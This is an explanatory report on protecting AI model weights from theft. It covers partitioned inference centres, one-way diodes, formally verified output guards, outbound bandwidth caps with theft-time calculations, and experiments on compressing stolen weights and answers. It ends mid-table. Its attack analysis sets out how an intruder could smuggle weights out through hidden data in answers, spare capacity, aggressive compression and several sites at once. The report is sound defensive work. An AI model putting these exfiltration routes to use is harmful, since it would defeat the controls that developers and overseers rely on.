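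In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" approach to engineering, designers include only the features that the building needs, make the components for that purpose, and apply formal methods to the ones that security depends on most. Suppose outgoing messages may not exceed 4,000 bytes. A commercial firewall could enforce this limit, but it would also include an operating system, a web page for administrators and many unused functions. A purpose-built circuit needs little more than a counter that cuts the message off at the limit, so there is far less for attackers to exploit or experts to check.

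Under the design's severe restrictions, connectivity is limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter the building. RAND acknowledges that this makes the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for a consumer assistant that searches the web and gets new features every week.

RAND claims that operators can build such centres today from proven technology. This must refer to the parts, since RAND also advises operators to begin detailed design and prototyping. Even if a certified diode and a verified protocol each work perfectly, a mistake in connecting them can leave a security gap. The claim is still more plausible for such a centre than for a whole AI company. RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, but such a centre avoids much of the difficulty because it does no training and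 its software rarely changes.

### The designs compared

| Design | Partitions | Permitted flows | Parts that must work | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer data centres (2024) | Inner with the weights, outer facing users, optional third for researchers | Prompts in; answers out under a total limit; weights possibly carried in by hand | Outgoing cables, bit counters, building, searches of staff | The public and the developer's researchers |
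| SL5 Network (draft, March 2026) | Air-gapped network with Weight Enclaves inside it | Screened data in; limited output from enclaves; larger transfers on encrypted media | Hardware bandwidth limit, code signing, encryption devices, vetted staff | The developer's staff and its AI research systems |
| NIST zones (draft, July 2026) | Computing, storage, access and management | Requests and answers through a gateway; large files both ways through a transfer node; optional rate limits | Gateway, transfer node, management and monitoring software | AI data centres in general |
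| Secure inference data centre (August 2026) | Strictly separate realms | One-way flows through diodes; messages that follow verified protocols | Diodes, verified components, building | National security, emergency response, pilot projects |
| Receive-only terminal (2026) | One for each terminal | Data in; nothing out except what the user reads | One-way receiver, terminal, delivery of keys | People who work at the terminal |

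The two designs that focus most on weight theft are the inner and outer data centres and the SL5 Network. Both rely on a physical limit on outgoing data, and neither uses a diode as a main measure.

### One weight update, step by step

No single published design covers every step of a public service, so the following example combines several. It uses the 1-terabyte model and an inference partition that receives data through two diodes, one from the weight store and one from the front end. Answers leave through a guard and a slow outgoing line. RAND's summary doesn't specify where each diode goes, so the positions here are an illustration. The other steps that fill gaps between the published designs are also marked "illustration".

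1. Two authorised people approve the new version, at least one of them with the highest clearance. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires this for operations on the weights.
2. They sign the file together with the model's name and version number. (Illustration.)
3. A proxy beside the weight store sends the file through the diode in a loop. (Illustration. Greenblatt would have staff carry the file in, and the SL5 standard prescribes an encrypted drive for transfers above an enclave's limit.)
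4. A staging server inside the partition reassembles the file and deletes it if the signature check fails. (Illustration.)
5. The staging server runs the new model on a fixed set of questions and compares the results with those that the developer recorded before release. It then copies the weights to the server groups. (Illustration.)
6. The server groups change over one at a time, so the service keeps running. No receipt can return through the diode, but each answer can carry a version number, and the front end can report that number to the people who released the model. (Illustration.)

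The last step gives the operators confirmation without opening a path to the weight store. They shouldn't rely on it too much, though, because an intruder who controls the inference servers could keep an old model running and attach the new number to its answers.

### One user request, step by step

Greenblatt described this path in more detail than the movement of the weights, so fewer of the steps are illustrations.

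1. The user's prompt reaches the front end, where a gateway checks the account and applies rate limits, as in Guo and Tomlinson's draft. The front end gives the request an identification number, which comes from Greenblatt.
2. The front end sends the prompt and the number into the partition. It adds a random seed, a number that fixes the choices a model would otherwise make by chance. These items also come from Greenblatt. In the example they cross a diode, and a guard rejects anything except plain text below a set length. (Illustration.)
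3. An inference server generates the answer using the seed. (Greenblatt.)
4. The server compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one. The front end has the same weaker model, whose theft would do little harm. Where the weaker model would have predicted the next word anyway, the server needs to send almost nothing. (Greenblatt.)
5. The outgoing guard checks the format and length of the message, and adds its size to the running total. It then sends the message over the slow line. (The total and the slow line come from Greenblatt. The format check is an illustration.)
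6. The front end looks up the identification number, restores the text with its weaker model and sends it to the user. The partition never returns the prompt or the seed, because the front end already has both. (Greenblatt.)

Most users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, which requires sending many small messages. Greenblatt proposed combining them, for example by putting ten tokens from each of 128 requests in one message. With very good compression, such a message might contain only about 100 bits of text. Standard internet headers add at least 320 bits to each message, so Greenblatt assumed that the operator would write a new networking protocol with much shorter headers.

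Short headers also leave a thief less room to hide data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes hidden signals from message headers, timing and the analogue properties of the signal. The gateway serves a different purpose, letting an outside inspector check that a computing cluster runs only the work its owner has declared. The owner and the inspector distrust each other, so the design avoids any processor that both would have to trust. It uses passive fibre splitters and generates any random numbers it needs through a procedure like a joint coin toss. An AI company could use similar equipment at the edge of an inference partition.

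An attacker's request follows the same six steps as anyone else's. If the prompt exploits a flaw in the serving software at step 3, the attacker controls what the server writes from then on. The guard at step 5 is the first equipment outside the attacker's control to examine the output, so the service depends heavily on that guard.

### What it means to prove that a guard works

Testing can check a guard on only a tiny share of possible messages, because a 3,000-byte message can take 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Formal verification proves a statement about every possible input, and a computer program checks each step of the proof. Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services explain in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that a security guarantee combines a specification of what the system should do with a set of assumptions and a proof.

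A specification for the outgoing guard could have two rules:

- Every message has exactly *L* bits, and the guard fills unused space with zeros.
- The guard sends one message every *T* seconds, even if the servers have nothing to say.

In *n* intervals the guard then sends *nL* bits, which can form at most 2ⁿᴸ different sequences, so the servers can't pass more than *nL* bits of information through it in that time, whatever software they run. With *L* at 30,000 bits and *T* at a hundredth of a second, the limit is 3 megabits per second, the speed of the outgoing line in the earlier example. Because the schedule is fixed, the servers can't send extra information through the timing of messages.

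This result holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the guard limits only how much information leaves and does not identify stolen weights. A thief can encode part of the weights as ordinary sentences, and even a perfectly verified guard will send them out at the permitted speed. Verification therefore makes the outgoing limit dependable but does not determine how low it should be.

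The proof also depends on conditions outside the guard's program, and each one gives an attacker somewhere to look.

The hardware has to behave as the proof assumes. If an attacker can double the speed of the guard's clock, twice as much data leaves. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, said a proof gives no protection against hardware faults or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests found more flaws afterwards.

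The program that runs has to match the program in the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. FlashProve exists as a research paper, a formal description in the proof language Lean, and working code. Anthropic's team does not promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

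The guard's specification has to express what the owner wants. Cade Metz of the New York Times stressed this point in *Cyber Defence*, adding that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. If the specification omitted the fixed schedule, for instance, a proof could succeed while the timing leaked data. Inc. Russia also reported that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft fear that specifications written by AI could give developers a false sense of security.

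All traffic has to pass through the guard, because a proof about the guard does not cover a maintenance cable that bypasses it. Fox Crypto attaches the same condition to its diode.

Verified software has nevertheless done well against real attackers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a test by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which experienced hackers failed to defeat flight control software built with formal methods. They had direct, privileged access to the software, which almost always lets attackers succeed. An intruder on an inference server would be similarly placed to attack the guard. This was one test of one system, but the comparison is fairly close because a guard also has a narrow, specialised job.

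### How much code a proof can cover

Formal verification used to be too expensive for all but small programs, and AI is changing this quickly. RAND conceived and funded HighVoltage, a project in which the companies Galois and Math, Inc. use AI to attempt a proof about WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the target as about 1,200 lines of Linux code that handle the opening exchange between two computers. A successful proof would show that this code follows the protocol's specification and never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, but it would not cover the rest of Linux.

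That target is close in size to pydiode, the file-transfer program by Story and den Besten, so a proof about a similar program seems realistic. A proof about Lidi would take much more work because it relies on far more code from other developers.

Google DeepMind has already gone further with the encryption protocol behind Signal and WhatsApp. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that AI agents verified Signal's core cryptographic code in four weeks, writing more than 6 million lines of Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure. The makers of a guard could test their specification in the same way, using deliberately broken versions of the guard. If the proof still succeeded for a guard that ignored its length limit, they would know the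 specification was incomplete.

Verified software is awkward to update even when the first proof takes little work. Inc. Russia reported that Apple verified a cryptographic library and is now cautious about changing it because the audits take so long. Keeping software unchanged, one of the restrictions in RAND's data centre, avoids this problem but also delays repairs.

*Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), on the discussion site Society Speaks, reports that RAND examined in June 2026 whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Proving an entire inference server correct would be a huge task, since it runs frequently changing drivers, machine learning libraries and management software from many suppliers. A partition makes the task smaller because designers can leave the server's software unproven if everything it sends must pass through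 a guard simple enough to verify.

Proofs are less useful for the incoming guard. Designers could prove that it admits only plain text below a certain length, which would block malformed packets and hidden program files. It would still admit a plain-text prompt that causes the model to misbehave, because nobody has precisely specified what makes a request harmful.

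## Calculating how much data may leave the inference servers

A verified guard can hold the outgoing line to a fixed speed, but the operator has to choose that speed. It must be high enough for users to get their answers, but low enough that a thief can't send out the weights before anyone reacts. Whether such a speed exists depends on how much text the model writes compared with the size of its weights.

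### The counting argument

The limit on the verified guard comes from a counting argument that also applies to theft. If *n* bits leave the inference partition, a thief outside can use them to distinguish at most 2ⁿ files. The example model's 1-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits. If those bits were random and fewer than 8 trillion left the partition, the thief would have to guess the rest. A thief who was 100 bits short would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of guessing the exact file.

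An outbound cap is a hardware limit on how many bits may leave the inference servers. It limits the amount of data regardless of content, so it doesn't have to recognise stolen data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* makes the same point about limits on the links between computing clusters, which measure only the amount and rate of traffic, not its content. The cap can also be very simple. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues expect it to need fewer than 200 lines of code, or none if the cable itself is slow enough.

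Real weights are not random, so a thief can compress them, and an approximate copy may be good enough. A thief who already has an earlier version of the model needs only the differences. The count of outgoing data also has to include every route out of the servers, such as the timing of messages and the drives that staff carry.

A limit on outgoing data protects only large files. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a particular task. A 100-megabyte adapter could leave in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

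### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *f* × *R*)

- *S* is the size of the weights in bits.
- *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress them.
- *f* is the share of the outgoing channel that the thief can use.
- *R* is the outbound cap in bits per second.

For the 1-terabyte model and a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses the whole channel and doesn't compress the weights needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Tenfold compression shortens this to about 9 days. With the same compression but only 1 percent of the channel, the theft takes about 926 days. A factor of ten is consistent with RAND's advice on the effective size of a model, and Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, reported factors of up to 16.

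The cap also limits how many people the service can help. A token of English text has about four characters, or 32 bits, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the service can send 3.6 million 500-word answers a day, roughly a third of what the earlier example service needs.

| Outbound cap | Tokens per second | 500-word answers per day | Whole channel, no compression | Whole channel, tenfold compression | 1% of channel, tenfold compression |
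|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 kilobits per second (RAND's 5 percent a year) | 400 | 46,000 | 20 years | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | 3,100 | 360,000 | 2.5 years | 93 days | 25 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 31,000 | 3.6 million | 93 days | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 3 megabits per second | 94,000 | 10.8 million | 31 days | 3 days | 10 months |

Doubling the cap lets the servers send twice as many answers, but it also halves the time an attacker would need to steal the weights. RAND's suggested limit gives good protection, but it allows only 46,000 answers a day, which would suit a government department better than a public chatbot.

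The value of *f* depends on how the thief uses the channel. A thief who replaced every answer with stolen data could use all of it, but the operators would notice that the service had stopped working. Hiding data inside real answers is slower. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an attack that leaks 128 bytes in each user session. In a service that sends ten million 3-kilobyte answers a day, hiding 128 bytes in each answer would use about 4 percent of the output. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed model would take a little over two years, and stealing a tenfold compressed copy would take about 78 days.

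Greenblatt expected thieves to have trouble using much more than a small share, because users would notice if the answers got worse and large amounts of fake traffic would be hard to conceal for months. But a thief could more easily use spare capacity. Demand varies during the day, so the cap has to be higher than the average traffic. If a line of 1 megabit per second carries 300 kilobits of answers on average, a thief can fill the other 700 without delaying anyone. That makes *f* 0.7, and the compressed copy leaves in about 13 days. Someone watching a traffic meter would notice this attack, since the line would stay full through the night.

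Rinberg and colleagues describe the cap as a way to give people time to respond. Without it, thousands of servers could each send out a small part of the weights before anyone acted. The cap might make the theft take days or weeks, which gives staff a chance to find the intruder. If the theft takes about two years, newer models may have made the stolen one much less valuable. A cap that makes the theft take nine days is therefore useful only to a company that can detect and stop an intruder in that time.

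### Lifetime output compared with the number of parameters

The calculation would be easier if a model generated less data over its entire deployment than its weights contain. Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that this might be nearly true of a company's most powerful model.

If a company spent far more on running a model than on training it, it would usually do better to train a stronger one. Greenblatt therefore expected a top model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens over its lifetime as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between model size and data, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model processes in use are prompts, which don't have to leave the partition.

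For the example model, which has a trillion parameters, this gives 20 trillion training tokens. Suppose the model processes the same number of tokens in use and generates a tenth of them. Its lifetime output is then 2 trillion tokens, or two per parameter. At 32 bits per token, the output takes up 8 terabytes, eight times the size of the weights. If the model processes a hundred times as many tokens, the output is 800 times the size of the weights.

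Greenblatt relied on compression to reduce the amount of data leaving the servers. One estimate assumed that GPT-4's weights took up about 1 terabyte and that each generation would be ten times larger, so the weights of a future GPT-6 would take up 100 terabytes. If GPT-6 wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token they would be as large as the weights, and as ordinary text 32 times as large. Whether the output is smaller than the weights therefore depends at least as much on compression as on the number of tokens.

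Greenblatt called the ratio of output to parameters the main source of uncertainty, and thought that AI companies could estimate it better from their private data. Greenblatt had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject before giving the plan a 25 percent chance of a strong guarantee. The post's argument excluded the smaller models that companies train to be cheap to run, because these can write far more tokens than they have parameters.

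### Output volumes in 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely publish how much text each model writes, so outsiders have to estimate it. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models produce about 1 terabyte of text a day. If a model's weights were also 1 terabyte, an outbound cap just high enough for this traffic would delay a thief by only one day.

The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It uses two bytes per token, a 50 percent share for output, and a factor of four to allow for OpenAI's larger size. The calculation wrongly puts a trillion tokens at 500 gigabytes, when at two bytes each they come to 2 terabytes. But 50 percent is probably too high a share for output. A reader who looked at OpenRouter's figures suggested 10 percent, which would bring the corrected total to 0.8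 terabytes a day. That is close to the original estimate, mostly because the two errors happen to offset each other.

Google's volumes are larger and have grown quickly. *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reported 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026 through the company's APIs, the interfaces that outside developers use. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by October. If a tenth of those tokens were output, Google was sending developers about 1.7 gigabits of text per second. A single line of that speed could carry the example model out in 78 minutes, but no single partition would need such a line because the traffic comes from many models in many places.

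A total for one model allows a better test. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) gives the total for the 16 days after Neon's launch on 18 November 2026. It doesn't separate input from output, but if a tenth was output, that would be 10 trillion tokens, or 40 terabytes of plain text. If Neon's weights took up 1 terabyte, its output over those 16 days would have been 40 times the size of its weights. A cap set at that average output rate would let the uncompressed weights out in less than ten hours.

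These numbers would not match Greenblatt's estimate even for a much larger model. At the same pace, Neon would write about 114 trillion tokens in six months. If the model had 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, the plain text would still be about 46 times the size of the weights. Compression to 0.1 bits per token would reduce it to about a seventh of their size. For a popular commercial model, the counting argument can't rule out theft over the model's lifetime unless compression works extremely well.

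Greenblatt has also become less confident, writing in a later comment on the post that the plan was "somewhat less compelling" because companies, OpenAI in particular, had moved towards smaller models. They moved mainly because of reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer and are therefore cheaper to run if they are small. But users don't usually need to see those notes, so much of the extra text can stay inside the partition. Published token totals may include the notes, in which case the estimates above overstate how much data has to leave.

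The trend in model size may also be reversing. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) reports that customers mostly want Google's cheaper Flash models, while Pichai expects the next frontier models to be much larger. That division would suit an outbound cap, because a company could serve most of its traffic with a small model in an ordinary data centre and keep the largest model, which would have less traffic, behind the cap.

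Agents make the volume harder to predict because a person reads only so many answers in a day, while an agent can send commands around the clock. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that have their own cloud computer and browser and keep working on a task after the user has left. The same event introduced a model that can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. As plain text, a response of that length would take about four seconds to send over a line of 1 megabit per second.

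Images and video are a bigger problem. A 1-megabyte image takes up as much data as about 330 of the 500-word answers, and a 1-megabit-per-second line could deliver only 10,800 such images a day. Spider's Web reported that people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana model. At 1 megabyte each, those would take up 50,000 times as much space as the example weights. Streaming video to a single viewer at 5 megabits per second would require five 1-megabit-per-second lines.

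*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) also considers images and audio harder to limit than text, and suggests compressing them with weak models placed on both sides of the boundary. Another solution is to keep the image generator outside the partition, where it would draw each picture from a written description of a few hundred bytes sent by the protected model. This works only if the company can accept the theft of the image generator.

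### Rate limits, totals and multiple sites

A limit on the total amount of data sent can prevent a theft that a rate limit would only delay. If thieves can compress the example model tenfold, the operator would have to shut off the outgoing line before it had carried 100 gigabytes. The example service sends 30 gigabytes a day and would reach that total in a little over three days. The line could stay open for two years under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a year.

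Karvonen calculated that at 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 2,000 days to send out 2 terabytes of weights. Tenfold compression would reduce this to 200 days. The daily limit is low enough to frustrate an impatient thief, but it doesn't cap the total sent over time, so a thief who kept sending data could eventually complete the copy.

Replacing the model can restart the count if the new weights are different enough. If they are only slightly different, most of the fragments a thief has already collected remain useful. Greenblatt suggested regularly changing the order of the model's neurons to make old and new fragments harder to combine. The reordered model gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places. A thief with access to the servers could undo the shuffling by sorting the neurons into a standard order, though this might be hard to do unnoticed.

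A practical cap may limit both the long-run rate and the size of bursts. Rinberg and colleagues mention token bucket rate limiting, a standard method in which a "token" is a permission to send data, not a word. Permissions build up at a steady rate *R* until the bucket reaches its capacity *B*, and each bit sent uses one up, so no more than *B* + *Rt* bits can leave in a time *t*. The service can then handle a busy hour without a permanently higher cap. If *R* is 1 megabit per second and the bucket holds one day's allowance, a thief with a tenfold compressed copy finishes in about eight days instead of nine.

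A company with many data centres has to add up the caps of all its sites. Suppose ten sites hold the same model and each may send 1 megabit per second. An intruder who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which cuts the time from 93 days to about 9, or to 22 hours with tenfold compression. If the ten sites share a total of 1 megabit per second, the original times apply, but each site can serve only a tenth as many users.

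The traffic figures for a whole company are less alarming if an intruder can enter only one site, because the intruder then has to work within that site's cap. One reader of Rinberg and colleagues estimated that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day, and put the size of the weights in about the same range. But sites that run the same software share its flaws, so a careful operator should assume that a capable attacker can enter all of them.

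### The SL5 standard's assumption

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on the counting argument for the cap on its Weight Enclaves. It states that the argument assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the company has to use other controls.

The assumption is reasonable for a network with no public users. It would probably fail for a model like Neon. Even inside a company, AI systems that do research all day could write a lot, so the company would need to measure their output before relying on the cap.

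The standard calls for companies to set a cap based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that theft would take unacceptably long. It gives no figure for the cap and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. One figure would not suit every company because, under the formula, a company with a 10-terabyte model can allow ten times as much outflow as a company with a 1-terabyte model for the same delay. Both would still need values for *c* and *f*, and an acceptable value for *T*.

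The standard also requires monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic. The NIST control it builds on calls for regular tests in which staff try to get data out. Such tests could show whether the hardware enforces the cap and whether anyone notices an attempt.

### Ways to send less

An operator who reduces the necessary output can lower the cap without turning users away. The reduction improves security only if the operator then lowers the cap, because otherwise a thief has more spare capacity to use.

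The simplest way to reduce the output is to keep the model's reasoning text inside the partition. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending only the answer reduces the output by 95 percent. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends removing reasoning text before a response crosses the boundary. A later request may need that text, however, and Greenblatt pointed out that the servers would then have to store it and give it identification numbers that the front end could refer to. People checking the model's reasoning would also have to work inside the partition or have a monitoring system select a few cases for them.

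Some services generate several answers to a question and return the best one. If the service chooses inside the partition, it can generate 16 answers and send out only one. Greenblatt credited this idea to Beth Barnes and advised keeping the rejected answers for later inspection and having another AI system monitor all of them.

Developers can also train a model to give shorter answers, and then compress those answers. Shorter answers benefit users too, as long as they don't leave out something the user needs.

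Moving the heaviest users of bandwidth inside the boundary can reduce outgoing data even further. If a researcher tests a model on a million questions, sending out the 500-word answers would occupy a line of 1 megabit per second for almost seven hours. If the program that marks the answers runs inside, it can send out a table of scores in less than a second. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends this kind of summary. It also suggests that the protected model could send out only a general plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could write the details.

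The same approach could work for coding agents. Shivam describes a cloud version of OpenAI's Codex that gives each task an isolated workspace with the project's files and tools. If that workspace were next to the inference servers, thousands of commands could stay on the local network, and only the finished code would have to leave. But the workspace runs programs that nobody has approved in advance, which the SL5 standard forbids inside an enclave, so the workspace would need its own partition, much like Greenblatt's intermediate data centre for researchers. Outgoing data would fall less for an agent that browses the web, because its searches still have to leave the network.

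Greenblatt suggested offering other heavy customers a discount to work from such a partition. Staff may be harder to accommodate. One reader of the post, a former employee of a defence contractor, pointed out that researchers may want to download large sets of model outputs or server logs to their own computers for analysis. Greenblatt thought the total volume would probably be manageable if the company took precautions with very large logs. A theft that reached only the researchers' partition would also do less harm than one that reached the internet, because the company controls the partition's accelerators and can limit how many are available.

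## Experiments on compressing weights, compressing answers and checking outputs

An operator setting an outbound cap needs to know how far a thief can compress the weights (*c*) and how much of the outgoing channel the thief can use (*f*). The operator also needs to know how far the answers will compress, because that determines how low the cap can go. Three papers from between November 2025 and April 2026 measure some of these quantities, which operators would otherwise have to guess.

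### How small a stolen copy can be

AI companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but these models still have to answer quickly. A thief can accept a copy that doesn't work until it has been restored and repaired. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much further this lets a thief compress the weights in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then expanded each model to full size and retrained it briefly to recover performance lost in compression. Retraining the smaller model took 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in its original training. They measured the remaining performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

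| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Reduction from 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.9 times |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 7 times |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 14 times |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.7 times |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.5 times |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 5.3 times |

The last column gives *c* for the example model, which has a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. As a control, Brown and colleagues retrained random weights in the same way. The resulting model scored 25.6 percent on the smaller model's test, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the retraining.

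They describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression with no loss of performance, which slightly overstates it. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a factor of about 14, and the model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its log loss, which rises as the model gives the correct next token less probability, went from 3.28 to 3.69. That means the probability fell by about a third on average.

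The larger model lost much more, 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, and may have needed more. At 3.01 bits the new method did no better than AQLM, an existing method for models that have to run in compressed form, so the thief's advantage appeared only at more extreme compression.

Brown and colleagues have weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract of up to 100-fold compression. They compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter and found that the average error in the weights hardly grew, but they lacked the resources to test whether the restored model still worked. Large networks tend to have small individual weights, so the average error can be low even if compression has destroyed most of the useful information.

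If the example model behaved like Qwen2-1.5B, a copy at 1.15 bits per parameter would be 144 gigabytes and take 13 days to send over a line of 1 megabit per second. The poorer copy at 0.58 bits would take a week. These results are close to RAND's advice to assume a tenfold reduction. At 0.1 bits per parameter, however, the whole model would be 12.5 gigabytes and take 28 hours to send. An operator who plans to rely on a cap should test how far its own model can be compressed, since nobody outside the company can.

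Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would change a theft from a public service. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 100 million daily users, and a thief who controls 0.2 percent of the accounts and can use a tenth of the text they receive for hidden data. By their formula, stealing the weights through text answers alone would take 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent a day, as they assumed, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and 4 days with it.

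The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the daily risk of detection fixed, although a thief who sends more data is easier to notice. They also left out the computation needed to compress the weights on the hacked servers, which staff might spot. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, which is slightly more compression than the level at which the smaller Qwen model lost eight points.

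All of this favours the thief, and the defences in the same paper only partly offset it. Training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by only 3 to 10 percent. Brown and colleagues also tested a defence similar to the reshuffling Greenblatt suggested, in which the server keeps transforming the weights without changing the answers. A known mathematical procedure largely undoes the transformation. They recovered a single layer easily, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

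They preferred a third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding the mark takes a tenth of a second, and all 128 bits of it survived further training. They did not test it against deliberate removal. The mark can only help trace a copy that has already left.

### Arithmetic coding with a shared weaker model

The operator can use compression too. In Greenblatt's method, the same weaker model sits on both sides of the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this method works.

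The basic technique, arithmetic coding, turns a message into one number between 0 and 1. For each token, the sender uses the weaker model's predictions to divide the current range among all possible next tokens, with larger parts for likelier tokens. The sender keeps the part for the token the strong model actually wrote, then divides that part in the same way for the next token.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the strong model replies with four tokens, "The", "capital", "is" and "Paris". The probabilities in this example are invented.

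| Token | Weaker model's probability | Range that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 50% | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| capital | 80% | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.32 |
| is | 90% | 0.14 to 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Paris | 75% | 0.23 to 0.5 | 0.42 |

A token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so the four tokens take 1.89 bits in total. Any number from 0.23 up to 0.5 identifies the answer. Binary numbers that start with 0.01 run from 0.25 to 0.5 in decimal, so the server can send only the two digits 01. As plain text, the answer has 20 characters and takes 160 bits.

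The front end has the user's question and the same weaker model, so it can divide the range in the same way and see which token's part contains the number at each step. A real message also has to mark where it ends. Less likely tokens take more bits. If the weaker model had given "Paris" a chance of one in a thousand, that token alone would have taken about ten bits.

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model, as the weaker model and tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Unmodified, it compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size. They then trained small LoRA adapters for ten topics, such as code and role play, and had a program choose one based on the user's prompt. This compressed the text to 10 percent of its original size, even though the program identified the right topic only 55 percent of the time.

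These percentages are relative to about 15 bits per token, the length of a plain number identifying an entry in Mistral's vocabulary. The version with automatic selection used 1.45 bits per token. Plain text uses about 32, so the operator could lower the cap by a factor of 22. This is a real gain for the defender, but it is less compression than even Greenblatt's more cautious estimate of 1 bit per token.

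The operator can compress answers further by rewriting them. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest model in that series, to solve 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but harder to predict, because they lacked stock phrases such as "Step 1". After arithmetic coding, they were 3.9 percent of the original size, or 3.4 percent when Opus wrote ten versions and the program kept the smallest. That is about half a bit for each token of the original solution.

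Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points when the program selected answers by size. Rinberg and colleagues did not measure whether the short versions were clear or helpful, and a student might well prefer the long ones. Writing ten versions of each answer also takes roughly ten times as much computing as writing one.

All these methods require both sides to calculate exactly the same probabilities, but different machines can round numbers differently. One mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable. Earlier experiments mostly avoided this problem by compressing and decompressing on one machine, which a partitioned service can't do. Restarting the code at regular intervals limits the damage to one block, but Rinberg and colleagues still consider reliable decoding across machines an open problem.

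### Ten yes-or-no questions

The paper's title refers to a more radical scheme, based on the game Twenty Questions:

1. The weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes its own answer outside the boundary.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about that answer, such as whether it has read a phrase correctly.
3. Opus, inside the boundary, replies to each question with one bit.
4. Haiku uses the ten bits to revise its answer.

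The questions don't have to cross the boundary if the inference partition also runs Haiku and produces exactly the same questions. If the two copies might differ, Rinberg and colleagues suggest sending the questions in through a data diode. Then only the ten bits have to leave the partition, however long the final answer is.

The experiments tested the scheme on eight sets of problems with checkable answers. The table covers the problems that Haiku initially got wrong and a stronger model solved. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions without help from Opus.

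| Test | Problems | Solved with ten bits from Opus | Solved with Haiku alone |
|---|---|---|---|
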